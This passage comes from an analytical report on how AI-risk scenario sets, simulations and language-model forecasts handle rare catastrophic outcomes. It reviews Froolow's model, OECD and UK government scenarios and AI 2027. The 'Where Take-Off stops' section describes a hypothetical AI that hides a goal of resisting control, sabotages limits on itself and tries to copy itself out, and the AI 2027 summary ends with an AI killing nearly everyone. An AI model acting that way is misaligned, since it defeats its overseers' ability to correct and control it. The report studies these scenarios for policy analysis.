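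The simplest method is *forced inclusion*, in which the analyst keeps the catastrophe as a separate case with its own probability and reduces the other futures as usual. In the invented set, this leaves two cases for the other 99 futures, which k-means groups by score into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The table compares this result with the other methods' results, using an actual future to represent each group.

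| Method (invented set) | Scores of the cases kept, with weights | Expected loss | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 futures | 1 (40%), 2 (35%), 3 (20%), 4 (4%), 5 (1%) | 1,064 | 20,800 |
| K-means on scores | 1 (40%), 2 (35%), 3 (25%) | 29 | 100 |
| K-means on losses | 2 (95%), 4 (4%), 5 (1%) | 1,050 | 20,800 |
| Spread-out cases (KKZ) | 1 (40%), 2 (55%), 5 (5%) | 5,006 | 100,000 |
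| Forced inclusion | 1 (75%), 3 (24%), 5 (1%) | 1,025 | 20,080 |

Forced inclusion brings the expected loss within 4% of the truth, but it merges the two most common kinds of future. The groups preserve 74% of the variance in the scores, compared with 92% for ordinary k-means. With a fourth case, the groups are {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {5}, the expected loss is about 1,028, and 96% of the variance is preserved. For a report with three scenarios, adding the catastrophe as a fourth may be better than replacing one of the others with it.

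The rule works only if the catastrophe is in the original set and someone has decided that it deserves a place. Whether it does can be hard to judge when the extreme case might be an error. The Government of British Columbia's *Global climate model ensemble selection* discusses this problem for climate models that predict unusually strong warming. Other evidence suggests that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the planet by between 2°C and 5°C, so models outside this range may add needless uncertainty. But they may also be useful as examples of unlikely but very harmful outcomes. The guidance calls both views valid and says the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. The evidence for the upper limit is weaker than for the lower one, so analysts have less justification for excluding the hottest models than the coolest ones.

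## When the judgments come from simulations or language models

Analysts can get the futures for a scenario report from a panel, but they can also run a computer simulation thousands of times or ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for forecasts and storylines. Simulations of AI risk often produce many low-risk results and a few alarming ones, so a typical run is a poor guide to the full range of results. Language models tend to repeat their most typical answers, so they can leave out a rare future before anyone starts choosing scenarios.

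### Multiplying uncertain steps

Many models of AI risk describe a catastrophe as a chain of steps that all have to happen. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of step *i* given that the earlier steps have happened, a chain of six steps gives

risk = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the computer picks a random value for each one from a plausible range and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of risks.

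In an invented example, the risk is the product of the six probabilities, each equally likely to be 20%, 60% or 100%. The products are skewed even though these values are symmetrical around 60%, because a draw of 20% divides the risk by three compared with a draw of 60%, while a draw of 100% multiplies it by only 1.67. The mean risk is 4.7% and the median is 1.4%. Only about one run in eight gives a risk of 10% or more, but those runs account for 62% of the mean.

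When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, here 0.6 multiplied by itself six times, so finding it doesn't require a simulation. The simulation adds an estimate of the spread around that mean.

### Froolow's model

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is a much-discussed example. A health economist writing as Froolow entered it in a 2022 essay contest sponsored by a philanthropic fund. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 15% if AGI is invented, and offered prizes for arguments that would change that estimate.

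Froolow adapted a chain of steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and asked readers of three online forums to estimate the probability of each step. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, assuming AGI exists and the earlier steps happen | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI systems | 97.2% |
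| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. Froolow then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. In each run, the computer independently picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. Across 5,000 runs, the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which became the headline result. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave 50% or more.

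The essay attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty seriously. Other figures, some of which Froolow calculated at readers' request, suggest that the fall came mostly from the choice of average.

| Treatment of the same survey | Risk |
|---|---|
| Product of the six averages in the table above | 18.7% |
| Shuffled answers, mean of the runs | 9.65% |
| Shuffled answers, median of the runs | just under 3% |
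| Shuffled answers, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together, mean | 17.3% |
| Each person's answers kept together, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The six averages behind the 18.7% are geometric means of odds. When Froolow multiplied ordinary means instead, the result was 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean, as expected for independent draws. The rest of the fall, from about 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from using the geometric mean of odds to summarise the runs.

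That rule gives an odd answer here. If each run represents a world we might live in, the 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is already more than the headline figure of 1.6%. Froolow defended the geometric mean of odds as a weak preference and said the main point was the distribution, which no single average could replace.

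Shuffling the answers also assumes that people's views on different steps are unrelated. One reader illustrated the problem with two forecasters, one who gives every step 10% and one who gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, it almost always includes several of the low ones, and the mean falls to 2.6%. The effect was smaller in the actual survey, but keeping each person's answers together still nearly doubled the mean, from 9.65% to 17.3%. Froolow considered a difference of this size tolerable when the estimates range over factors of ten or more.

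The result also depends on a few very low answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

Another objection is that AI risk may not depend on a single chain of steps. If there are several independent routes to catastrophe, the risk is the chance that at least one of them leads there. With three routes of 5% each, that is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, and adding another route raises the risk, whereas adding another uncertain step to a chain lowers it. Froolow found only one published model with explicit steps and probabilities, Carlsmith's, and acknowledged that the essay barely tested other structures. The essay's skewed distribution does follow from multiplying uncertain steps, but its survey can't show that AI risk really has that structure.

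### What a median run leaves out

Froolow compares the situation to buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. A house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, compared with 1% for any other house. If he wired 18% of the houses, the average risk is about 10%, although no house has that risk and the median is 1%. A buyer who learns only the average might pay for expensive insurance, when the sensible step is to find out who did the wiring.

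A scenario based on the median run would describe one of the safe houses. If the simulation also determines whether each house burns down, about 90% of the runs contain no fire, so a typical run has none. Similarly, in a simulation of AI futures, most runs would end without a catastrophe whenever its overall chance is below 50%, and a typical run would look the same whether that chance is 1% or 40%.

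A report needs at least one scenario each for safe and dangerous worlds, with its probability, to represent a mixture of the two. But a spread of simulated risks doesn't prove that such a mixture exists. One reader imagined two forecasters who would both answer 50% in the survey. The first thinks survival depends on a fair coin toss. The second thinks AI is equally likely to be very easy or very hard to control, with a 1% or 99% risk of disaster respectively. Froolow's runs show how much people disagree about the steps, and that disagreement may not match the ways the world could actually differ.

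### Sampling futures from a language model

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word according to probabilities. If someone asks it for a scenario 50 times, the answers form a kind of simulation, but they have to vary to be useful for finding rare futures.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers were to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired answers to different requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, so asking several models may add less variety than expected.

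*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers overstate the case. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

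Their own test is more informative about tails. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and recorded what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, while 23 other comparisons each appeared in fewer than 1%. Many of the rare comparisons came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so answers on other subjects may be less lopsided. But if scenarios of AI futures follow a similar pattern, a writer who asks models for one scenario at a time will mostly get the same one.

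Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, and found that people tended to rate the more typical text as more helpful. If several answers are equally good, their theory implies that this further training changes the original probability *p* of each answer to

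new probability = *p*^*γ* / (the sum of *p*^*γ* over all the answers),

where *γ* is greater than 1. The stronger the raters' preference for typical text, the larger *γ* is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model originally writes a catastrophe scenario 1% of the time and an ordinary one 99% of the time. With *γ* = 2, the catastrophe's share falls to about 0.01%. The chance that 50 samples include no catastrophe rises from 61% before the training to 99.5% afterwards. The 1% and 0.01% measure how often the model writes a catastrophe scenario, which can differ greatly from the probability it gives when asked for a forecast.

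One proposed remedy, *verbalised sampling*, is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Asking only for answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.1%, increased diversity further. The probabilities may not be the cause of the gain, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalised sampling does about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for many answers in one request without probabilities.

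Making a model choose its words more randomly is less promising. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that much of the added variety consisted of invalid answers, because unusual continuations include bad ones as well as good ones. Someone searching for rare AI futures this way would have to separate unlikely but coherent answers from incoherent ones.

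Automated scenario planning can also hide rare futures. *Polyscene* (2026) describes an IBM system that scores each plan it generates using estimated likelihoods, then clusters the plans into scenarios. A rare future could score badly and then be clustered with milder ones.

### Language models as forecasters

The best recent evidence shows that models give a particular rare event too much probability when someone asks about it, even though their answers cluster on typical ones.

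Real events happen only once, so nobody can observe whether their true probability was 1% or 5%. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using simulated worlds. They ran a city-building game to a certain date, gave 24 language models a written report on the city, and asked about events such as future disasters. They then replayed the game 1,000 times from that date with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurred served as its true probability.

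On 940 questions with true probabilities of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%, the models' 24 average forecasts were all too high, ranging from 5% to 30%. In a strategy game, the average forecasts were between 13% and 34% for events with an average probability of 2%. More capable models overestimated the probabilities less in the city game, and the size of the error depended on details of how the researchers asked the questions.

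Part of the overshoot comes from selecting questions by their true probability. A forecaster who makes random errors will look too high on events with a 1.5% chance, because there is little room to be too low. The researchers also mostly used the lowest reasoning setting. Still, no model did better on the city questions than someone who answered 5% every time, so the models did poorly on the kind of event that matters here.

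Tests on real events give more favourable results, but they are too coarse to show how models handle very unlikely events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes models as fairly well calibrated on events to which they gave less than a 10% chance. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covers 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport, and reports that the stronger of two models was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. A result for all forecasts below 10% doesn't show whether a model gives 5% to events that have a 0.1% chance. The 60 judgment scenarios in *OptimismBench* (2026) leave out the tail altogether, because they were chosen so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%.

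Forecasts of quantities can err in the other direction. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked for values that the outcome should exceed 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded those values 55.8% of the time, so the upper part of the forecast distribution was too low. Forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States had the same problem.

A high upper tail can also be wrong. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave language models the early part of 50 simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models gave worse long-range forecasts because they raised their 90th percentiles to follow the growth. When growth was linear, more capable models did better, even though those series could also drop suddenly. In one real case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices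 in the late 1980s. Its output included the possibility that a currency reform would end the hyperinflation, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

Both findings can be true, because Merrill and colleagues compared stronger models with weaker ones, while the 55.8% is an average over all 24 models. AI capabilities have grown quickly, and people disagree about whether that growth will continue. A language model's extreme forecast for AI may therefore come from little more than extrapolating past growth, and a user can't assume that one standard correction works for every question.

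### Language models as summarisers

If a ministry uses a language model only to condense what human experts wrote, the summary might drop the qualifications that described the tail outcomes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. All ten models have been superseded, so those rates may not apply to current models.

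Suppose an expert report says that most of a panel put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, but five of its 100 members put it at 20%. A summary that says "Experts put the risk below 1%" attributes the majority's view to the whole panel and omits the five higher forecasts. This kind of error is plausible given that the study measured whether claims became too broad, but the study didn't count how often summaries kept dissenting forecasts.

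*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that language models tend to give helpful, decisive answers rather than express uncertainty, and so seldom use words such as "possibly". Leaving out one such word in a summary of tail risks can make an unlikely outcome seem expected, or a tentative reassurance seem firm.

### A test with a known answer

None of these experiments used scenarios of AI catastrophe, and there seems to be no published test that does. The experiments with metaphors, city disasters and scientific abstracts show that the relevant errors are possible, but not how often a model would leave out a catastrophe with a 1% probability when it condenses a panel's forecasts into four scenarios.

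A direct test would start from a distribution the researchers already know. They could invent a panel of 100 forecasters with written reasons and a full set of probabilities, including a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. They would then ask a language model to write four scenarios with probabilities, and instruct it to make the set represent the panel's whole distribution. Without that instruction, leaving out the catastrophe might be a reasonable choice about scope.

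Readers who don't know the original probability, *p*, would check which scenarios describe the catastrophe and add up their probabilities to get the surviving probability, *q*. If none describes it, they would record whether the branch was omitted or absorbed into another scenario. The ratio *q*/*p* is below 1 when the summary suppresses the tail and above 1 when it exaggerates it.

The researchers would need to repeat the task many times, because an average can conceal what most readers would receive.

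| Invented results for 100 scenario sets, *p* = 1% | Average *q* | Sets without the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Every set gives it 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 80 sets omit it and 20 give it 5% | 1% | 80 |
| Every set gives it 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 90 sets omit it and 10 give it 1% | 0.1% | 90 |

In the second row the model is accurate on average, but four out of five ministers would read a report without the catastrophe.

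Several comparisons would help explain why a summary lost the tail. One would compare a panel that agrees on the 1% with a divided panel whose average is 1%, to see whether a minority tail disappears more often. Another would replace the catastrophe with an equally unlikely triumph, to see whether the model drops rare outcomes in general or only terrible ones. A third would apply the same numbers to a fictional industrial hazard, in case the model replaces the panel's estimate with a figure for AI risk that it learned in training. Human scenario writers should do the same tasks, since we otherwise couldn't tell whether using a language model makes the problem worse.

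## What published AI scenario sets did with extreme outcomes

Nobody can run that test on the scenario sets governments already use, because those sets don't include probabilities. But their methods are documented, so one can trace the most extreme outcomes from the first interviews to the finished text. Three official publications from 2026 discuss outcomes more extreme than their main scenarios in variants, separate chapters or an outlook to 2040, where a reader who remembers only the main scenarios may miss them.

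### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues wrote their paper for the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries that advises governments on policy. Their scenarios for 2030 are called Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They range from AI systems about as capable as those of 2025, in Progress Stalls, to systems that match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, in Progress Accelerates.

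The team reviewed research, extended past trends and interviewed nine technical experts. They asked the experts, among other things, what peak performance they expected from AI by 2030. In the eight published questions, the team never asked for a probability or mentioned harm. People asked what they expect tend to give the middle of their distribution, and the experts' answers matched the two middle scenarios. All nine still thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. For some, that range included *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds the most capable humans at most or all tasks. Others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

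The paper doesn't give the number of experts meant by "some", or how likely they thought superintelligence was. Readers can't tell, for example, whether one expert put it at 30% or eight put it at 2%, so they don't know whether this tail was a minority view or a widely shared one.

In each scenario, AI also has a score from 1 to 5 on each of nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In Progress Accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots and physical tasks.

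Each scenario has two variants. The three slower scenarios have fairly modest variants, such as one in which AI can't retain what it learns. The variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence, defined here as a score of 5 on all nine abilities, and superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues call only these two "speculative".

Superintelligence scores ">5" on seven abilities. Because the scale ends at human level, a system slightly better than a good human scientist would get the same score as one that outperformed all living scientists combined, though the two could mean very different futures for humanity. The executive summary describes the four main scenarios and mentions variations only in passing, so readers who stop there won't see superintelligence as distinct from Progress Accelerates.

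The set contains no catastrophe, even in the superintelligence variant. Like LEAP's three levels of progress, its scenarios describe what AI can do but not how that affects people. Each scenario has a historical comparison, which for Progress Accelerates is the falling cost of DNA sequencing.

This choice of scope is defensible, since the harm AI does will also depend on who controls it and how safe it is. The OECD presents the scenarios as a baseline for analysing AI's potential impacts, which others would have to add. Hobbs and colleagues also state that their set doesn't cover every plausible future. But if a ministry adopts the four scenarios as its whole picture of AI's future, that picture will leave out catastrophes, even though nobody at the OECD judged them too unlikely to include.

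### From four scenarios to one sentence

The larger *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts, according to its foreword. Governments commissioned the series after a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts guided the latest edition.

The executive summary covers the possible paths to 2030 in one sentence. Progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The sentence merges the OECD's two slowest scenarios and leaves out that acceleration could lead to AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

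Bengio and colleagues cover severe tail risks elsewhere in the assessment, with separate chapters on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control. They also note in the opening pages that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

It does divide the material in a way that could make one kind of catastrophic branch harder to see. People who fear a loss of control often imagine that AI research speeds up, systems become far more capable than their operators, and the operators then lose control. The part on capabilities covers the speed of progress, while the part on risks covers loss of control. Someone who reads only the first part, perhaps to plan for the labour market, will learn that very fast progress is plausible but not why it worries people.

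The two publications are also far from independent. Seven of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed had roles in the Safety Report, Bengio as its chair and the other six as senior advisers. If both publications treat an outcome the same way, that is only slightly stronger evidence than if one did.

### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The British government documented its selection more fully than the OECD did. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes work the office did quickly in 2023 for that year's summit. The team listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 under each heading. Choosing one outcome per heading gives 32 combinations.

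The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help identify the five most "diverse and interesting", and the team wrote a story for each. More than 70 experts contributed to the whole project.

A rare catastrophe could be removed at any of these steps. "Plausible" meant that the experts generally felt a scenario could happen, which is a hard standard to meet for an outcome that only a minority takes seriously. Pairwise checks can remove a combination that looks odd but would be disastrous. The vote could remove an extreme future or keep it, since extreme futures are often interesting. No step gave a combination extra weight for the harm it would cause, whereas an analyst who grouped futures by loss would do so.

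Two of the five chosen scenarios have the highest possible score for capability. The team deliberately left out largely benign scenarios because they wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. The set therefore leaned towards bad outcomes, at least for ordinary harms, and counts against the claim that scenario sets systematically suppress them.

The team treated superintelligence as a "wildcard" outside the five scenarios. They described wildcards as "possible, but not likely" by 2030 and suggested that policymakers use them as shocks to test plans against. Readers therefore still see the outcome and get a rough idea of its probability, which a bare list of scenarios would not give them. But testing a plan against all five scenarios already takes a lot of work, and a busy department might well leave the wildcard out.

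### What the 2026 update merged

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of five scenarios. The team rewrote every scenario and added job losses as a sixth heading. An annex records which old scenarios each new one resembles, so readers can see how merging affected the extremes. The table gives the scores for the four most relevant scenarios, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Capability | Openness of access | Safety | Use |
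|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier (2026) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The team merged the two advanced scenarios from 2023 into one, called Take-Off. One of the originals had dangerous systems that people used relatively little, and the other had fairly safe systems that people used everywhere. Take-Off has the low safety score of the first and nearly the heavy use of the second, which makes it more dangerous than either. An algorithm that averaged the two would have given a safety score of 2.5, but the writers could combine the worst features of both.

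The merger also removed a different kind of disaster from the set. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release highly capable models that anyone can download, and accidents and misuse do serious damage. In Take-Off, the notable developers have stopped releasing such models. Open Frontier still has open access, but its AI has the lowest capability on the scale. No scenario in the new set makes the most capable AI available to everyone, although that may be the most likely setting for a small group to cause a biological catastrophe.

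Both Take-Off and Open Frontier mention that people could misuse AI's scientific abilities to cause serious harm, so this is a case of absorption, and it is well documented. The team said it merged the two old scenarios because they overlapped, and gave the free place to Augmented Growth, a new and much more hopeful scenario, to balance risks with opportunities. Both reasons are sensible, but adding a good future while keeping the set at five scenarios meant that a bad one had to share its place with another.

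The scale also hides differences among disasters. The office explains that its scores of 1 and 5 aren't absolute limits. The lowest score for security means that systems often evade control, and that malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. A world in which this kills thousands of people would score 1, the same as a world in which it kills a tenth of humanity.

These scenarios also share people with the other publications. Hobbs was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed them. The AI Security Institute, a British government body whose staff included one of the OECD's nine interviewees, helped produce them. Some of the descriptions are also very similar. In the middle scenarios of both sets, people give AI systems high-level direction, and the systems work towards an objective within those bounds on tasks that would take a person a month.

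### Where Take-Off stops

From 2029, the leading AI systems in Take-Off outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The most advanced one has developed a goal of resisting human control, which nobody intended or noticed during its training. It hides this goal and sabotages work that could limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Its operators, who are in an arms race with China, dismiss the warnings and let it run critical systems.

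By 2030 it has the means to cause severe harm, and the main story ends there. Unemployment is worse than in a recession, the economy is growing as fast as in the post-war boom, and there have been no mass deaths. A short "Outlook to 2040" after the story warns that AI systems could disrupt vital infrastructure or use their scientific abilities to do harm, and that in the most extreme case this could be an "existential threat". The executive summary also lists potentially existential harms among its key findings.

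The office included the catastrophe in its publication but left it out of the part that departments will test their plans against. A health official who asks how a hospital would cope in Take-Off will probably think about staff losing their jobs and patients relying on chatbots, because the story includes no casualties to plan for.

The 2030 end date explains much of this. Going by LEAP's median forecasts for rapid progress, about nine tenths of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 comes after 2030, so a team describing the most likely state of a dangerous world in 2030 would be right to stop before the catastrophe. The OECD's scenarios and the earlier British set also end in 2030, and this shared end date may remove more of the tail than any decision about which scenarios to keep.

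The 2026 report also suggests an exercise for "low probability, high impact events", in which officials imagine a shock and ask how their plans would hold up. It gives three examples: safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in every use, a big technology company falls permanently behind, and the whole world agrees on safety standards. The last is its example of an event that nobody expects. All three are worth considering, but none would prompt an official to think about mass deaths.

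How users adapt a scenario set after publication can matter as much as its original design. According to the office, the Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI for granted, kept three of the five scenarios, including Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to test more extreme conditions. These changes should have given extreme outcomes more weight, but the department also redefined the headings to suit health policy. The "security" heading originally covered whether AI would remain controllable and how effectively malicious people would exploit it. The department changed it to cover whether governance could manage risk "without constraining competitiveness".

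That question is natural for officials who buy technology for hospitals, but it is much narrower, and an AI system that resists all human control has no obvious place in the answer. This is one case, summarised by the office in less than a page, and the department may have discussed catastrophes in its interviews. Still, it illustrates Parson's point that scenario makers lose control over what users do with their scenarios.

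### The fastest scenario against events

These scenario sets can already be tested against the speed of AI progress, though not yet against catastrophes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For software tasks, the OECD paper starts from the 137 minutes that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached in August 2025 and uses a doubling time of seven months.

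Each scenario then assumes something different about later doublings. The table's November 2026 figures follow from those assumptions, and the last column gives the paper's own figures.

| Scenario | Assumption | November 2026 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then no change | 4.6 hours | 4 hours (rounded down) |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 8.4 hours | 2 days |
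| Progress Continues | Each doubling takes seven months | 10.1 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 11.2 hours | Over a month |

On the top path, the first two doublings take 7 and 6.3 months, so the length reaches 548 minutes after 13.3 months. The third doubling would take 5.67 months, of which 1.7 have passed by November 2026. The length is then 548 × 2^(1.7/5.67), or about 675 minutes.

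METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than twice the figure for the OECD's fastest scenario. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which the fastest scenario doesn't reach until 2028. There was already a gap in February 2026, when the OECD paper appeared. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for that month, compared with about 4 hours on all four of the OECD's paths.

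The comparison isn't exact, because METR's November figure comes from new and harder tasks, which could explain some of the difference. The OECD text also gives the starting point in one place as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. Starting from 217 minutes would raise the top path to about 18 hours, still well below 27.

The four paths all missed because they started at the same speed. Hobbs and colleagues varied how the doubling time would change but gave every path a first doubling of about seven months, so after 15 months the three paths that kept rising were less than three hours apart. A wider range of starting speeds would have worked better. The British report has a similar problem. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, but the introduction describes a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is one doubling every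 three months.

In Hobbs and colleagues' top scenario, which arrives in 2030, each doubling is 10% faster than the last. They call this figure "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. A reader who sees only the scenario's name and date can't tell how much the date depends on this guess.

The mathematics of this path also explains why its chart has to stop somewhere. If every doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

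7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

Taken literally, the projections imply that AI could complete tasks of any length by the middle of 2031. The team stopped them at one month because they thought task length was no longer a useful measure of ability beyond that point, so everything longer appears as "more than a month". That cutoff is reasonable, but the chart doesn't show where the fastest scenario goes after it leaves the top of the page.

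The one-month limit is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is a month of work around the clock. Someone working 40 hours a week would need more than four months. The 24 days in the table are also 24-hour days, since doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours. A reader who takes them for eight-hour working days will underestimate the projected ability by a factor of three.

This is evidence that an official scenario set's range was too narrow, much like the coal forecasts Morgan described. It concerns the speed of progress on software tasks, and AI can improve very fast without causing a catastrophe. But speed is related to risk, since LEAP's median expert expects as much risk by 2030 under rapid progress as by 2050 under slow progress. A ministry that used the OECD's range to decide how soon to prepare would probably have thought it had more time than it did.

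### A single story with a catastrophic ending

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario of recent years, tells one long story, whereas the official sets describe several short futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows an American AI company, at times month by month, as the company automates its own research. By late 2027, the company has a system that is far more capable than its staff and that they have reason to distrust.

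The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of the AI, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power in a prosperous world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the catastrophic ending first and added the second to show a more hopeful outcome.

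This scenario includes the tail, but readers can easily mistake it for a prediction. It is detailed, and each step causes the next, which led the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment to overrate the probability of an invasion of Poland. The probability that events will follow the whole sequence is tiny, even if something broadly similar is quite likely.

The title added to the confusion. When the story was published, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI at this level to arrive, but their median dates were later. An invented forecast shows how the most likely year can come before the median.

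| Arrival of highly advanced AI (invented forecast) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| After 2030, or never | 45% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs who sets a story in 2027 still thinks there is a 77% chance that the real date will be later. Some readers took the title as the group's forecast, and the group later added a note to explain the difference.

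The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since moved its forecasts closer to the scenario in response to events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all its authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This supports only the first half of the scenario. The dates and the ending are separate claims, so the biological attack in 2030 would not become just as likely if the early chapters came true.

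## Low-likelihood outcomes that climate assessments left out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has summarised climate science for governments since 1990, so researchers have had time to compare its early reports with later findings. The clearest omission is in its 2007 projections of sea-level rise this century, which left out the fastest way ice sheets could lose ice because nobody could model it well. When ice specialists later gave probabilities that included this kind of ice loss, their forecasts had a long upper tail.

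### Likelihood and confidence

Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports, assessing published research in cycles of five to seven years. They also draft a short summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), most of whose authors have worked on IPCC reports, traces how the panel has expressed uncertainty over six cycles.

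Since 2010, the IPCC's guidance has had two separate scales. On the *likelihood* scale, "virtually certain" means a probability of 99–100%, "likely" means 66–100% and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%. For a quantity such as sea level, the likely range usually runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that the result will be above the range.

The *confidence* scale runs from very low to very high and describes how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. Low confidence in a finding doesn't make it improbable. Scientists who have low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse may have equally low confidence that it won't. Readers can easily confuse confidence with probability, and the panel's 2000 guidance linked the two by defining "very low confidence" as a probability of 0 to 5%.

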